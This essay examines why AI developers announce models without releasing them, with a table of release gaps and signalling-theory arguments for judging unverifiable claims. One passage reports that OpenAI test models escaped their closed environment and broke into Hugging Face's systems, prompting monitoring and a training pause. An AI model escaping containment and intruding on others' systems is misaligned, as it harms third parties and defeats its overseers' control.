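# Announcing AI models without releasing them: what it does for investors, recruits and rivals, and for the pressure to release

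## What does it mean to announce an AI model without releasing it?

A developer announces an AI model without releasing it when it tells the public what the model can do but gives the public no way to use it. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train large AI models on vast amounts of text and other data so that they can answer questions, write software or work through long tasks. A model is in general release when any registered or paying user can reach it through an app or through a programming interface, which lets users' own software send it requests. General release may follow the announcement within a week, after a year or never.

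What outsiders know about a model is separate from who can use it. Suppose a fictional developer, Halden, has just trained a model named H4. If Halden's staff use H4 and tell nobody, H4 is unannounced. If Halden publishes H4's test scores but keeps the model to itself, it has announced H4 without releasing it. If it also lets thirty banks and software firms use H4, those firms have gated access, which is often paid, and everyone else still has only the announcement. H4 is unreleased in all three cases.

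A developer can stay silent about a model for months. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it to the public, as Stix, Pistillo and colleagues point out in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), and *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) adds that a developer may never release a model at all. The developer can still use such a model itself, which researchers call internal deployment, though they disagree about its limits. Stix and colleagues define it as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) include any model that does privileged tasks inside the company, such as AI research or generating training data, even if customers can use it too. The wider definition is more useful here because Halden's engineers would be unlikely to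 stop using H4 when customers got it. Internal deployment can therefore accompany silence, an announcement or general release.

### From rumour to general release

News of a model can come out in stages, though developers skip some and reverse the order of others. For H4, the first stage might be a post on X saying that Halden is testing something new. *We're waiting for AI models like they're Taylor Swift albums*, from the news site Axios, describes how such a claim usually spreads. A known leaker with about 34,000 followers posts it, an aggregator with more than 130,000 repeats it, and investors and writers add guesses. A few accounts have firmer evidence, because they take products apart and find traces of unreleased features. Outsiders can check little beyond those traces, and the rumours are sometimes wrong. Halden loses some of the surprise of a later announcement, but it can still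 deny everything.

Then Halden's chief executive tells an interviewer that the company has a model far ahead of anything on sale. Outsiders can confirm only that the executive said this. The remark carries little risk for Halden, because nobody has specified what would make it false. Economists call this cheap talk, a claim that is as easy to make when it is false as when it is true.

A staged demonstration reveals more. Halden films H4 building a working accounts program from a one-line request. If the film is honest, viewers learn that H4 managed this task once, and rivals also learn that Halden thinks the task worth showing. The film doesn't show how many attempts failed, or how many other tasks Halden tried before choosing this one.

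In a benchmark preview, Halden adds test scores to its claim about H4. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so outsiders can compare H4's published score with those of models they can use, but only Halden can rerun the test on H4. Charnock and colleagues still think such scores are valuable, arguing that results on tests of software and AI research work let third parties spot a jump in ability inside a company. They also list drawbacks for the developer: the harder tests require a lot of computing and careful choices of method, and details about a model's family can alert competitors to a new training run well before release. The best models may also be nearing the top of some of these scales, where outsiders can learn less from a score.

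Outsiders can verify some results without trusting the developer. Suppose H4 proves a theorem that mathematicians had failed to prove, and Halden posts the proof. Any competent mathematician can check it without access to H4, and so can a computer if the proof is in a formal language. The proof establishes the theorem, but not how much help people gave, how much computing the search took, or how well H4 would do ordinary office work. By posting it, Halden gives up the result and lets rivals know that the problem is within reach.

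Under gated access, the thirty chosen firms can try H4 on their own problems, which is a far better check than a film or a score. But Halden chose the firms and may bind them by contract, so the public hears from a selected group. Halden now has to spend computing power on serving H4 and trust the firms with the model. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, guesses in its 2026 essay *Beware delaying public deployment* that this kind of limited access misses most of the benefits of a public release.

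Critics, rivals and anyone who is curious can test H4 as they please only after general release. At that point Halden also loses most of its control over who uses the model and for what, and it must find enough chips to serve everyone who wants it.

### What a developer needs

How much Halden gains from an announcement depends on what it is short of. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed its accounts in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, so it is a convenient guide to what a frontier developer (one working on the most capable models) needs.

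*Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that customers paid Anthropic that amount in the first half of 2026. Five customers accounted for about a quarter of revenue over the first nine months, and nearly half of revenue came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which are also competitors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) counts $141 billion raised from investors, with $131 billion still on hand, against commitments of roughly $800 billion for computing. The cash would cover about a sixth of those commitments, and the rest has to come from future customers or investors.

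Lenders also provide money, and they look closely at who will repay them. In *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), the research organisation Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's data centres and chips. Anthropic had announced the building programme when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, so the lenders were relying on growth. They also had a guarantee on most of the chip debt from Broadcom, which gains from the chip purchases. Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on the largest guaranteed portion but wanted 8.5% on a portion that had no guarantee and ranked lower for repayment. A reputation for excellent unreleased models might help a company raise such a loan, but the company would still need cash for the lease payments that service it.

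Anthropic also needs staff. It had 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026 and pays them partly in shares. Nolan reports an operating loss of $693 million for the half-year and, by the company's adjusted measure, a profit of $1.6 billion, which excludes share-based pay and non-cash charitable gifts. Anything that raises the share price therefore helps Anthropic pay its staff. But the company warns investors that many employees joined for its safety mission and might leave if they came to think it was neglecting that mission.

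### Reasons to release and reasons to hold back

Revenue is Halden's plainest reason to release H4. Market share is close behind, because customers compare the products they can buy, and a brilliant model that stays in Halden's building does not stop them from moving to a competitor. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 partly to a rough patch in the practical quality of its models relative to rivals'. (Slower is relative: revenue still rose 45% in three months, to $16.8 billion.)

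Users also find faults that staff miss. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that companies often improve a public model when its problems become visible, but that internal use generates no such signals. Release also builds Halden's reputation, because once thousands of strangers have used H4, people no longer have to take the company's word about it.

But running a trained model for users takes inference compute, and there may not be enough of it. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives a rough estimate that demand for tokens, the word-sized pieces of text that models read and write, is growing about tenfold a year, while the world's capacity to produce them grows about 3.4-fold. By the same calculation, the newest Nvidia chips could already have handled the world's traffic at the end of 2025 if requests were short or of medium length, so a shortage is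 closest for the long tasks that AI agents carry out. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that the big cloud companies would spend nearly $700 billion that year and still not buy enough to meet full demand. Developers also need the same chips for research. Epoch AI infers from press reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for research and training and $2.7 billion on computing for customers. The company's spending on compute and infrastructure reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

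Release also helps competitors, who can use H4 in their own research or train a cheaper model on its outputs, a practice known as distillation. *Beware delaying public deployment* calls the resulting acceleration of AI research plausibly the biggest drawback of release, but still judges that the benefits outweigh it. That judgement concerns society as a whole, so a developer that cares mainly about its lead could accept the reasoning and still keep the model to itself.

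Misuse, liability and government intervention are also reasons not to release a model. In its prospectus, as Nolan describes it in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026), Anthropic mentions malware, phishing and attacks on infrastructure, and warns that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. After a clash between Anthropic and the US administration in June 2026, the cloud analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might now hesitate to release its next model, fearing a government order that could cost it billions in revenue. Few of these risks apply to a model that only staff use. Stix and colleagues observe that developers also have weaker incentives to invest in safeguards for such a model.

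The remaining reason to withhold H4 is its value to Halden's own researchers. Stix and colleagues expect AI to automate AI research, a developer's scarcest labour, and they imagine a company going from hundreds of researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions. The company might then gain far more from using the model internally than from selling access. Anthropic already tells investors that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly perform its research. But Halden can use H4 and sell it at the same time, so this is a reason to withhold it only if customers would take chips that the researchers need, or if competitors would use H4 to catch up.

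### Credit, effect and motive

The effect of an announcement on this balance can be put as a sum. Let *R* be what Halden would earn from releasing H4 in sales and market position, *F* the worth of users' feedback, and *K* the full cost of release, including chips, help to rivals and the risk of misuse. Let *C₁* be the credit with investors and recruits that Halden has already won by announcing H4, and *C₂* the credit it would have after release. Halden gains by releasing if

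*R + F + (C₂ − C₁) > K.*

Suppose sales are worth 5, feedback 1 and full credit 4, and release costs 8. If Halden has announced nothing, *C₁* is zero, release brings in 10, and Halden releases. If an announcement has already earned it 3 of the 4 points of credit, release brings in only 7 and Halden holds back. If sales were worth 9, it would release in either case. This leaves open how large *C₁* can grow without users, and whether the credit in the bracket is ever large enough relative to *R* to change the decision. If H4 is worse than Halden has claimed, *C₂* falls below *C₁* and Halden would lose credit by releasing.

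The sum leaves out two things. Investors who put money into H4's promise are mostly paying for later sales, so the credit Halden gets from them may not last. Halden can also collect part of *R* through gated access, without a general release.

Holding H4 back could raise Halden's valuation even if nobody there set out to impress. Suppose its security staff find that H4 can break into ordinary company networks, so the managers withhold it. Newspapers report a model too dangerous to sell, and the next investors pay a higher price. When Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos model to about 40 organisations in April 2026, commentators pointed to both safety and business considerations. In *What Anthropic's too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO* (2026), Nolan quotes Paulo Shakarian, a professor of AI, who thought the arrangement was responsible and also good for the brand,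 and Richard Whaling, a security researcher who shared the worry about misuse but suspected that Anthropic also lacked the chips to serve the model widely. All of this could be true at once. Anthropic's legal form even calls for mixed motives. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against a public purpose, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

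A developer moved only by safety might still announce a model it was withholding. Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose what their internal models can do, so that outsiders can follow the risks, and a developer that took this advice would be announcing models it had not released. The effect of an announcement matters more than the motive for the pressure to release, since it changes the incentives of Halden's managers in the same way whatever they intended. Their motive does affect what they do next, because managers who feared misuse should release H4 once the safeguards work, while those who wanted the credit have less reason to hurry.

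## How long do announced models stay unreleased?

Of seven well-known models that developers announced before releasing, five reached the public in some version within ten months, a sixth probably did, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the seventh did. So far, announced models have usually been released, though often in a different version from the one announced.

The release gap in the table below is the time from the developer's first official claim about a model's abilities to the general release of that model or its nearest released relative. Leaks and private showings don't count as official claims, and gated access doesn't count as general release. If there has been no such release, the gap runs to 5 December 2026.

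| Model | First public claim | Form of the claim | Stated reason for holding back | General release | Gap in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (OpenAI) | 14 February 2019 | Paper, test scores, sample texts | Possible misuse for fake news, impersonation and spam | 5 November 2019 | 264 |
| Sora (OpenAI) | 15 February 2024 | Video clips | Safety testing; later also a shortage of computing | 9 December 2024, as Sora Turbo | 298 |
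| o3 (OpenAI) | 20 December 2024 | Benchmark preview | Safety testing | 16 April 2025 | 117 |
| Olympiad model (OpenAI) | 19 July 2025 | Contest result with proofs | Research experiment, not a product | None identified | 504 so far, unless it came out under another name |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 7 April 2026 | Test results and gated access | No adequate safeguards against misuse for hacking | 9 June 2026, as Claude Fable 5 | 63 |
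| Astra (OpenAI) | 1 August 2026 | Ten solved problems with machine-checked proofs | From 7 August, safeguards against cyberattacks | 4 September 2026, a day after a limited launch | 34 |
| Navier–Stokes model (OpenAI) | 8 September 2026 | Machine-checked proof | None stated outright; training was still under way | Probably 17 November 2026, as GPT-6.2 Astra | 70, or 88 so far if GPT-6.2 Astra is a different model |

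### GPT-2, Sora and o3

GPT-2 continued whatever text a user typed. OpenAI published a paper and samples in February 2019 but kept back the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. It then released GPT-2 in stages: a version with 124 million parameters on the day of the announcement, 355 million in May, 774 million on 20 August and the full model on 5 November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. The 264-day wait therefore applies only to the largest version. Release was also a bigger step than in the later cases, because OpenAI posted the model's files for anyone to download and could not have taken them back.

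Of the announced models that were eventually released, Sora, which makes video from written descriptions, took the longest, at about ten months. In February 2024 OpenAI showed clips of up to a minute and gave access to safety testers and a few artists, designers and filmmakers. It first explained the delay by citing safety and the need to learn from creative professionals. In the autumn its product chief, Kevin Weil, also cited the need for more computing power. In December OpenAI released Sora Turbo, a faster version, to paying ChatGPT users, though not at first in the European Union or Britain.

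OpenAI published benchmark scores for o3, a model that reasons at length before answering, in December 2024 and invited outside safety researchers to apply for early access. The wait that followed is harder to measure because OpenAI changed its plans. In February 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that o3 would not appear as a separate product, but he reversed that decision in April. The o3 that went on sale was also a different version from the one that earned the December scores.

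### The Olympiad model and Mythos Preview

In July 2025 OpenAI researchers announced that an experimental model had reached a gold-medal score on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school pupils, by solving five of the six problems. The researchers posted the model's proofs and said OpenAI did not plan to release anything that strong at mathematics for several months. The model had no product name that outsiders could match to a later release, so they cannot tell when, or whether, it was released.

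Models with its level of ability have certainly reached the public. OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems much harder than those in a school contest. Measured by ability, the wait therefore lasted at most 412 days, and probably far fewer, since models released earlier were already strong at mathematics.

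Ordinary customers got most of the ability of Mythos Preview 63 days after Anthropic announced it. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* recounts that the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for the preview. Anthropic then released Claude Fable 5 to everyone, at twice the price of its Opus models, and on the same day gave its existing partners Claude Mythos 5, the preview's successor. Both run on the same underlying model, but Fable 5 passes risky requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and requests that look like attempts at distillation, to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Ordinary customers therefore did not get the hacking skill that had made Mythos famous. Anthropic hoped to offer Mythos 5 to more vetted users but had no clear timeline.

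### Astra, from Washington to general release

Altman demonstrated Astra to politicians and regulators in Washington before its name was officially public, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI announces its "next major model" Astra*, which drew on reporting by The Information. OpenAI stressed that Astra could coordinate several AI agents (copies of a model that work through tasks using software tools) over long periods. It had not decided whether to call the model GPT-6, and there was no release date. Showing it to officials also had a practical purpose, since Astra was likely to be the first model to go through the US administration's new pre-release review of AI models.

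The official claim followed on Saturday 1 August, when OpenAI announced in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that an internal version of Astra, its "next major model", had produced new results on ten problems. Nobody had made progress on the main question in any of them for at least a decade. One result showed that non-sofic groups exist, settling a central open question in group theory. Others gave new limits on how densely spheres can be packed in high dimensions and on how well error-correcting codes can perform. OpenAI estimated that finding all ten solutions cost roughly $2,000 at its Sol model's prices.

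Staff and the model wrote up the arguments as manuscripts, and the model then rewrote each proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI's Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026) reports that the manuscripts run to 249 pages and that the Lean files contain no "sorry", the word that marks an unproven step. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, called the results "big news". The ten problems were a selection, however, and Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, said the company had also tried other major problems without success, though it had not spent much on each.

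Six days later OpenAI announced a delay. It said recent tests meant it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its own safety rules (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). A model is at that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a broad goal. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. A White House official told Axios that the company had volunteered its plan to delay the release (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

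An earlier accident had already slowed the work. In July, OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped their closed environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, on the latest models the company meant to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on 18 August. The new monitoring also used roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it watched.

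By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were now good enough for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to trick it into forbidden cyber work, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the model then on sale. Government officials had also examined Astra. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* describes a voluntary process in which officials could have access for up to 30 days. In the Axios interview, the day before Astra's launch, Altman was already promising "much, much, much more capable models coming soon".

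OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September to a limited set of organisations, with paying users to follow "over the coming days". Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) likened this to Anthropic's restriction of Mythos, but Astra's restricted phase was far shorter. Notebookcheck reports that subscribers on the $20 Plus plan got access a day later, but only in ChatGPT Work, an agent for longer jobs, and in the programming tool Codex. They needed the more expensive Pro plan to use Astra in the ordinary chat window. Amazon's cloud customers got it on 8 September, according to AWS's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026).

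OpenAI says safety work delayed parts of Astra's development and release over several weeks. It had never published a target date, so outsiders can't tell how much earlier Astra would otherwise have appeared. Even with the delay and the government review, this is the shortest gap in the table. OpenAI made its first claim about Astra when the model was nearly a product, whereas the Olympiad result came from a research experiment.

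### Has OpenAI released the Navier–Stokes model?

On the day Astra reached Amazon's customers, OpenAI announced a stronger model. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a machine-checked proof found by an internal model "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra". The proof shows that in the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, a smooth flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether this could happen, and the question was one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

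OpenAI had begun training this model on 28 August, only 11 days before the announcement, and was still training it at the time, so much of the gap that followed was ordinary development time.

Two months later, Altman spoke about the model at an energy conference in Abu Dhabi. *奥特曼：攻下千禧难题的GPT，即将上线* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, says he confirmed that it was the next GPT and would be out soon. The report connected his remark with signs that a model labelled "gpt-6.2-astra" was already handling some Codex traffic. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra two weeks after the speech, on 17 November (Rojas, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, 2026). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes it as the company's "new frontier model for your hardest projects". It is therefore very likely the Navier–Stokes model or a descendant, which would make the gap 70 days. Some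 doubt remains because the match rests on Altman's remark and the timing.

Customers did not get the whole system in any case. The proof took about 10,000 agents working at once, and they produced roughly 130 billion tokens of output on this problem. At GPT-6.2 Astra's list price of $40 per million output tokens, the output alone would cost $5.2 million. (By October, the Chinese report adds, the model was solving other open problems from a single prompt in about three hours each.)

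Customers could also learn little from the proof about what the product would be like to use. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wanted, and that most user feedback was negative. Altman conceded that OpenAI had more work to do to make its models pleasant to work with.

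### How to read the gaps

Leaving out models that are still unreleased would make the typical gap look shorter than it is, because one of them may end up with the longest wait. If GPT-6.2 Astra is unrelated to the Navier–Stokes model and the Olympiad model never came out, the five finished gaps are 34, 63, 117, 264 and 298 days, with a median of 117.

Medical statisticians face the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. They usually use the Kaplan–Meier method, which counts each unfinished case up to its last day of observation. Of the seven models, two come out by day 63, leaving five still waiting, or 71%. Observation of the Navier–Stokes model stops at day 88, so four models remain under observation. One of those four comes out on day 117, and the share still waiting falls to 71% × 3/4, or 54%. One of the last three comes out on day 264, and the share falls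 to 54% × 2/3, or 36%. This is the first time the share drops below half, so the median wait is 264 days. If GPT-6.2 Astra is the Navier–Stokes model, which is doubtful, the same method gives a median of 117 days, less than half as long.

The table shows how long some famous waits lasted, but it can't show how often developers announce models early. It can't include models that developers never mention, and OpenAI didn't announce GPT-4 during the six months it spent inside the company. Fortune (2026) reports that another unreleased OpenAI model played a key part in the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI has never publicly named that model and has since deactivated it, and outsiders might never have learned that it existed without the break-in. In May 2026 OpenAI published a disproof of a well-known conjecture in geometry and credited it to an unreleased model, but gave no name that anyone could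 match to a later product. Many other models go on sale the day they are announced, as GPT-6.2 Astra did.

The end date also depends on what counts as the same model. Only GPT-2 clearly reached the public in the form OpenAI had described. Astra came close, but the version on sale refuses to write working attacks on software flaws, whereas OpenAI measured its most striking hacking scores with the production safeguards off. The difference was larger for Google's entry in the 2025 Olympiad. Google DeepMind announced a gold-medal result on 21 July, and on 1 August Google released a faster variant to its top-tier subscribers. That variant reached only bronze level on the same problems in the company's own tests. The 11-day gap therefore applies only to the variant. The gold-medal model went to a small group of mathematicians and academics.

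The gaps between announcement and release seem to be shrinking. Those that began in 2026 lasted 34, 63 and probably 70 days, while the three earlier gaps that have ended lasted between 117 and 298 days. Part of the reason may be that developers are replacing models faster. GPT-6.2 Astra came out 75 days after the launch of GPT-6 Astra, and at that pace a model that waited as long as Sora would be about four versions out of date when released.

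But the trend looks stronger than it is, because no model first announced after 10 February 2026 could yet have gone unreleased for as long as Sora did. Six of the seven cases also come from one company, and all seven were chosen because they were famous. The sample is too small and too uneven to predict how long the next announced model will stay unreleased.

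## How can outsiders judge claims about a model they cannot use?

A good way to weigh a claim about an unreleased model is to ask how likely a weaker developer would be to make the same claim. If a weaker developer would be just as likely to make it, the claim carries no information, however impressive. Economists developed several versions of this idea decades ago for simpler things than AI models.

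### Signals that a weaker developer can't afford

Michael Spence, in *Job Market Signaling* (1973), asked how employers can identify productive workers before hiring them. In his main example, a good worker produces 2 and a poor worker produces 1. An amount of education *y* costs the poor worker *y* and the good worker *y*/2. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least *y\** of education and 1 to everyone else. Reaching *y\** then raises either worker's pay by 1. The poor worker won't do it if *y\** is above 1, but the good worker will as long as *y\** is below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the workers, even if they learn nothing useful. Education here is a costly signal, which shows quality because sending it would cost a weaker sender much more.

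Proving a hard theorem could separate strong developers from weak ones in the same way. Suppose that a reputation for being far ahead is worth 10 to any developer, and that solving a certain famous problem would cost Halden 4 in computing and staff time but would cost Tarn, a weaker fictional rival, 25. Halden would gain 6 by solving the problem and Tarn would lose 15, so investors who see the solution can infer that the developer behind it is strong. But this works only while the reputation is worth more than Halden's cost and less than Tarn's. If investors became so eager that the reputation was worth 30, Tarn would pay the 25 as well, and investors could no longer use the proof to tell the two companies apart.

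In Spence's model, workers differ only in ability, which alone determines how hard the signal is to acquire. AI developers also differ in how much computing they can buy, and a weaker model can often score higher if it runs for longer on each question. A high score therefore reflects both the model and the computing budget. A model's ability also varies by task, so it can excel at proofs and be mediocre at office work.

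An executive's boast about an unreleased model is what economists call cheap talk, a claim that is as easy to make when it is false as when it is true. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) that such claims can still be informative when speaker and listener want similar things, but become vaguer as their interests diverge. A company selling shares wants investors to think its model is strong whether or not it is, so investors have reason to discount its claims. Fear of later embarrassment may keep the company honest, but only if the claim was precise enough to be proved wrong and the model it eventually releases is the one it described.

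### How far should a claim move opinion?

An outsider who puts numbers on these judgements can combine them using Bayes' rule. For example, if 300 of 1,000 developers have a model far ahead of the rest, an outsider who knows nothing else would give any one developer a 30% chance of having such a model. If 90% of these strong developers would boast about their model, and 60% of the 700 weaker ones would too, then 270 strong developers and 420 weaker ones would boast. The probability that a developer that boasts is strong would be 270/690, or about 39%.

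Now suppose that half of the strong developers could produce a certain checked proof, but only 1% of the weak ones. The proof would come from 150 strong developers and 7 weak ones, so a developer that publishes it is strong with probability 150/157, or about 96%. The general rule is

*odds after the claim = odds before × (share of strong developers that would make it ÷ share of weak developers that would make it).*

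The odds before were 3 to 7. The boast multiplies them by 1.5 and the proof by 50.

These shares are invented, and the result depends heavily on the share of weak developers that could produce the proof. If 10% of them could do so by spending more on computing, the probability falls from 96% to 68%. An outsider assessing a real proof therefore needs to know roughly what ordinary models can already do on similar problems, and that changes every few months.

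By the same arithmetic, a developer that doesn't boast has about a 10% chance of being strong, because only 30 strong developers stay quiet, against 280 weak ones. When nearly every strong developer boasts, silence changes outsiders' estimates more than boasting does.

### When is silence bad news?

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, in separate papers of 1981, followed this reasoning to its conclusion for claims that listeners can verify. Suppose five developers have models that score 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 on a test, and any of them can prove its score at no cost. If all five stay silent, investors assume that each model scores the average, 30. The developers with 40 and 50 then do better by publishing. The remaining three average 20, so the developer with 30 publishes too. The last two average 15, so the developer with 20 also publishes. Only the developer with 10 stays silent, and investors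 can infer its score.

This argument assumes investors know that every developer has a score to publish. With AI models, they often don't know that a new model exists. During the six months in which OpenAI kept GPT-4 to itself, outsiders had no reason to expect a particular score. Ronald Dye showed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) that such doubt lets companies withhold poor results. The example changes if it includes five more developers that have no new model and that investors would value at 30 each. If the developers with scores of 10 and 20 also stay silent, the seven silent companies are worth 180 in total, or about 26 each. The developer with 20 is now better off staying silent, while the one with 30 still publishes.

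The argument leaves out that publishing can also alert rivals or, if a model is good at hacking, help criminals. Robert Verrecchia's *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) shows that when disclosure harms a company, it may keep even moderately good news to itself, so outsiders can no longer assume that silence means the worst news. Companies may therefore have the strongest reasons to stay silent about the most dangerous models.

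The argument also assumes that listeners can verify what they are told, but they can rarely verify a benchmark score. Grossman's and Milgrom's sellers have one quality to reveal, whereas an AI developer can choose among hundreds of tests. A missing score is suspicious only to someone who knows the developer ran the test.

### Choosing what to show

A developer can mislead outsiders with accurate scores by choosing which ones to publish. Suppose H4 and Tarn's best model are equally good, and the difference between their scores varies by chance across benchmarks, with a standard deviation of 3 points. On a benchmark picked in advance, H4's expected lead is zero. But if Halden runs 20 independent benchmarks and publishes only the result most favorable to H4, the published lead will average about 5.6 points, because the largest of 20 draws from a normal distribution lies on average about 1.87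 standard deviations above the mean. With 100 benchmarks, the lead would average about 7.5 points.

Real benchmarks overlap, so the effect is smaller. If each pair of score differences had a correlation of 0.5, the best of 20 would show a lead of about 4 points. If the developer published all 20 independent results, the false lead would nearly disappear, because the average lead would usually be within about 1.3 points of zero. Outsiders can therefore trust a developer more if it names its tests beforehand, or reports the same list for every model, than if its list changes with each announcement.

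Video gives a company even more freedom to choose what outsiders see. On 6 December 2023 Google published a film of about six minutes, *Hands-on with Gemini*, in which its new model appeared to hold a spoken conversation about live video of a person's hands. The most capable version, Gemini Ultra, was not yet on sale. Parmy Olson reported in the Bloomberg column *Google's Gemini Looks Remarkable, But It's Still Behind OpenAI* (2023) that the conversation had not taken place in real time or by voice. Google had given the model still frames from the footage and typed prompts, and had read parts of the exchange aloud for the film.

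In one scene of Google's video, the model appears to recognise a game of rock, paper, scissors from silent hand movements. Google's technical post shows that staff had shown the model all three gestures together, asked it what they were doing and hinted that it was a game. The video's description admitted that Google had cut the delays and shortened the answers, and Google maintained that the prompts and outputs were real. Viewers still came away believing that the model could follow live video unprompted, which the test hadn't involved. The technical post was better evidence than the video because it gave the inputs, which other people could later try on the released model.

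### What happened to o3's scores?

OpenAI's preview of o3 in December 2024 included two striking results, and outsiders tested the released model on both benchmarks the following April.

| Benchmark | Preview, December 2024 | Released o3, April 2025 | Main differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times the computing | 41% on the low setting, 53% on medium | Different model, less computing, tuning for chat |
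| FrontierMath | Just over 25% | About 10% | Different model and problem set, and perhaps less computing |

ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles in which the solver has to work out a rule from a few examples. ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs it, itself tested OpenAI's o3 preview on puzzles that were not public. Outsiders therefore had good reason to believe the scores, which ARC Prize reported in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, noted that the cheaper setting cost $6,677 for 400 public puzzles, or about $17 each. OpenAI didn't disclose the cost of the other setting, which used more computing. If cost rose in proportion to computing, the same puzzles would have cost more than $1.1 million at that setting.

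Customers never got that system. They bought a different version of o3 that used less computing, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). The preview handled only text, while the product also accepted images. OpenAI had also trained the preview on many of the benchmark's published puzzles, but it didn't train the product directly on them. With so many changes, nobody can tell how much of the drop from 76% to 53% came from the model and how much from the computing.

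In the April tests, the released o3 on its highest setting returned answers to only 37 of the 100 hidden puzzles. Of those answers, 82% were right, so the model was confirmed to have solved about 30 of the 100. ARC Prize found that the answers that came back soonest were the most accurate, probably because those puzzles were easier, and it kept the 82% figure off its leaderboard. The figure therefore doesn't show that the released model matched the preview.

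FrontierMath gave outsiders less protection. OpenAI announced a score of just over 25% when other models were scoring under 2% (Fortune, 2025). The public learned afterwards that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems, owned them, and had both the questions and the solutions, apart from a set of 50 for which it would receive only the questions. Epoch AI describes this arrangement in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* and concedes that many of the mathematicians who wrote problems didn't know the details. The arrangement doesn't show that OpenAI misused the problems, but anyone reading the December score had to trust that it hadn't.

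The released o3 scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it on FrontierMath. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*, a reprint of a TechCrunch report, lists possible reasons why this was below OpenAI's headline figure. Epoch AI used 290 problems, while an earlier version of the set had 180, and OpenAI may have used more computing power or better supporting software. OpenAI's December chart had also included a lower figure close to Epoch AI's, but headlines reported the higher one. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* later recorded a June 2026 update that dealt with errors in 42% of the problems. Old and new scores are therefore hard to compare, and a score can be wrong even when everyone involved is honest.

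In both cases, the release came too late and differed too much from what was announced to test the original claim. This weakens the fear of embarrassment that is supposed to keep developers honest when they make claims that outsiders can't check. A developer whose product falls short of its preview can say, often truthfully, that the two are different systems.

### A proof that anyone could check

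OpenAI's result on the unit distance problem was much easier to judge. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. A suitably scaled square grid gives slightly more than *n* pairs, and Erdős conjectured that the maximum grows no faster than *n* raised to a power that approaches 1 as *n* increases. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of *n*, the model's construction has at least *n*^(1+δ) such pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number.

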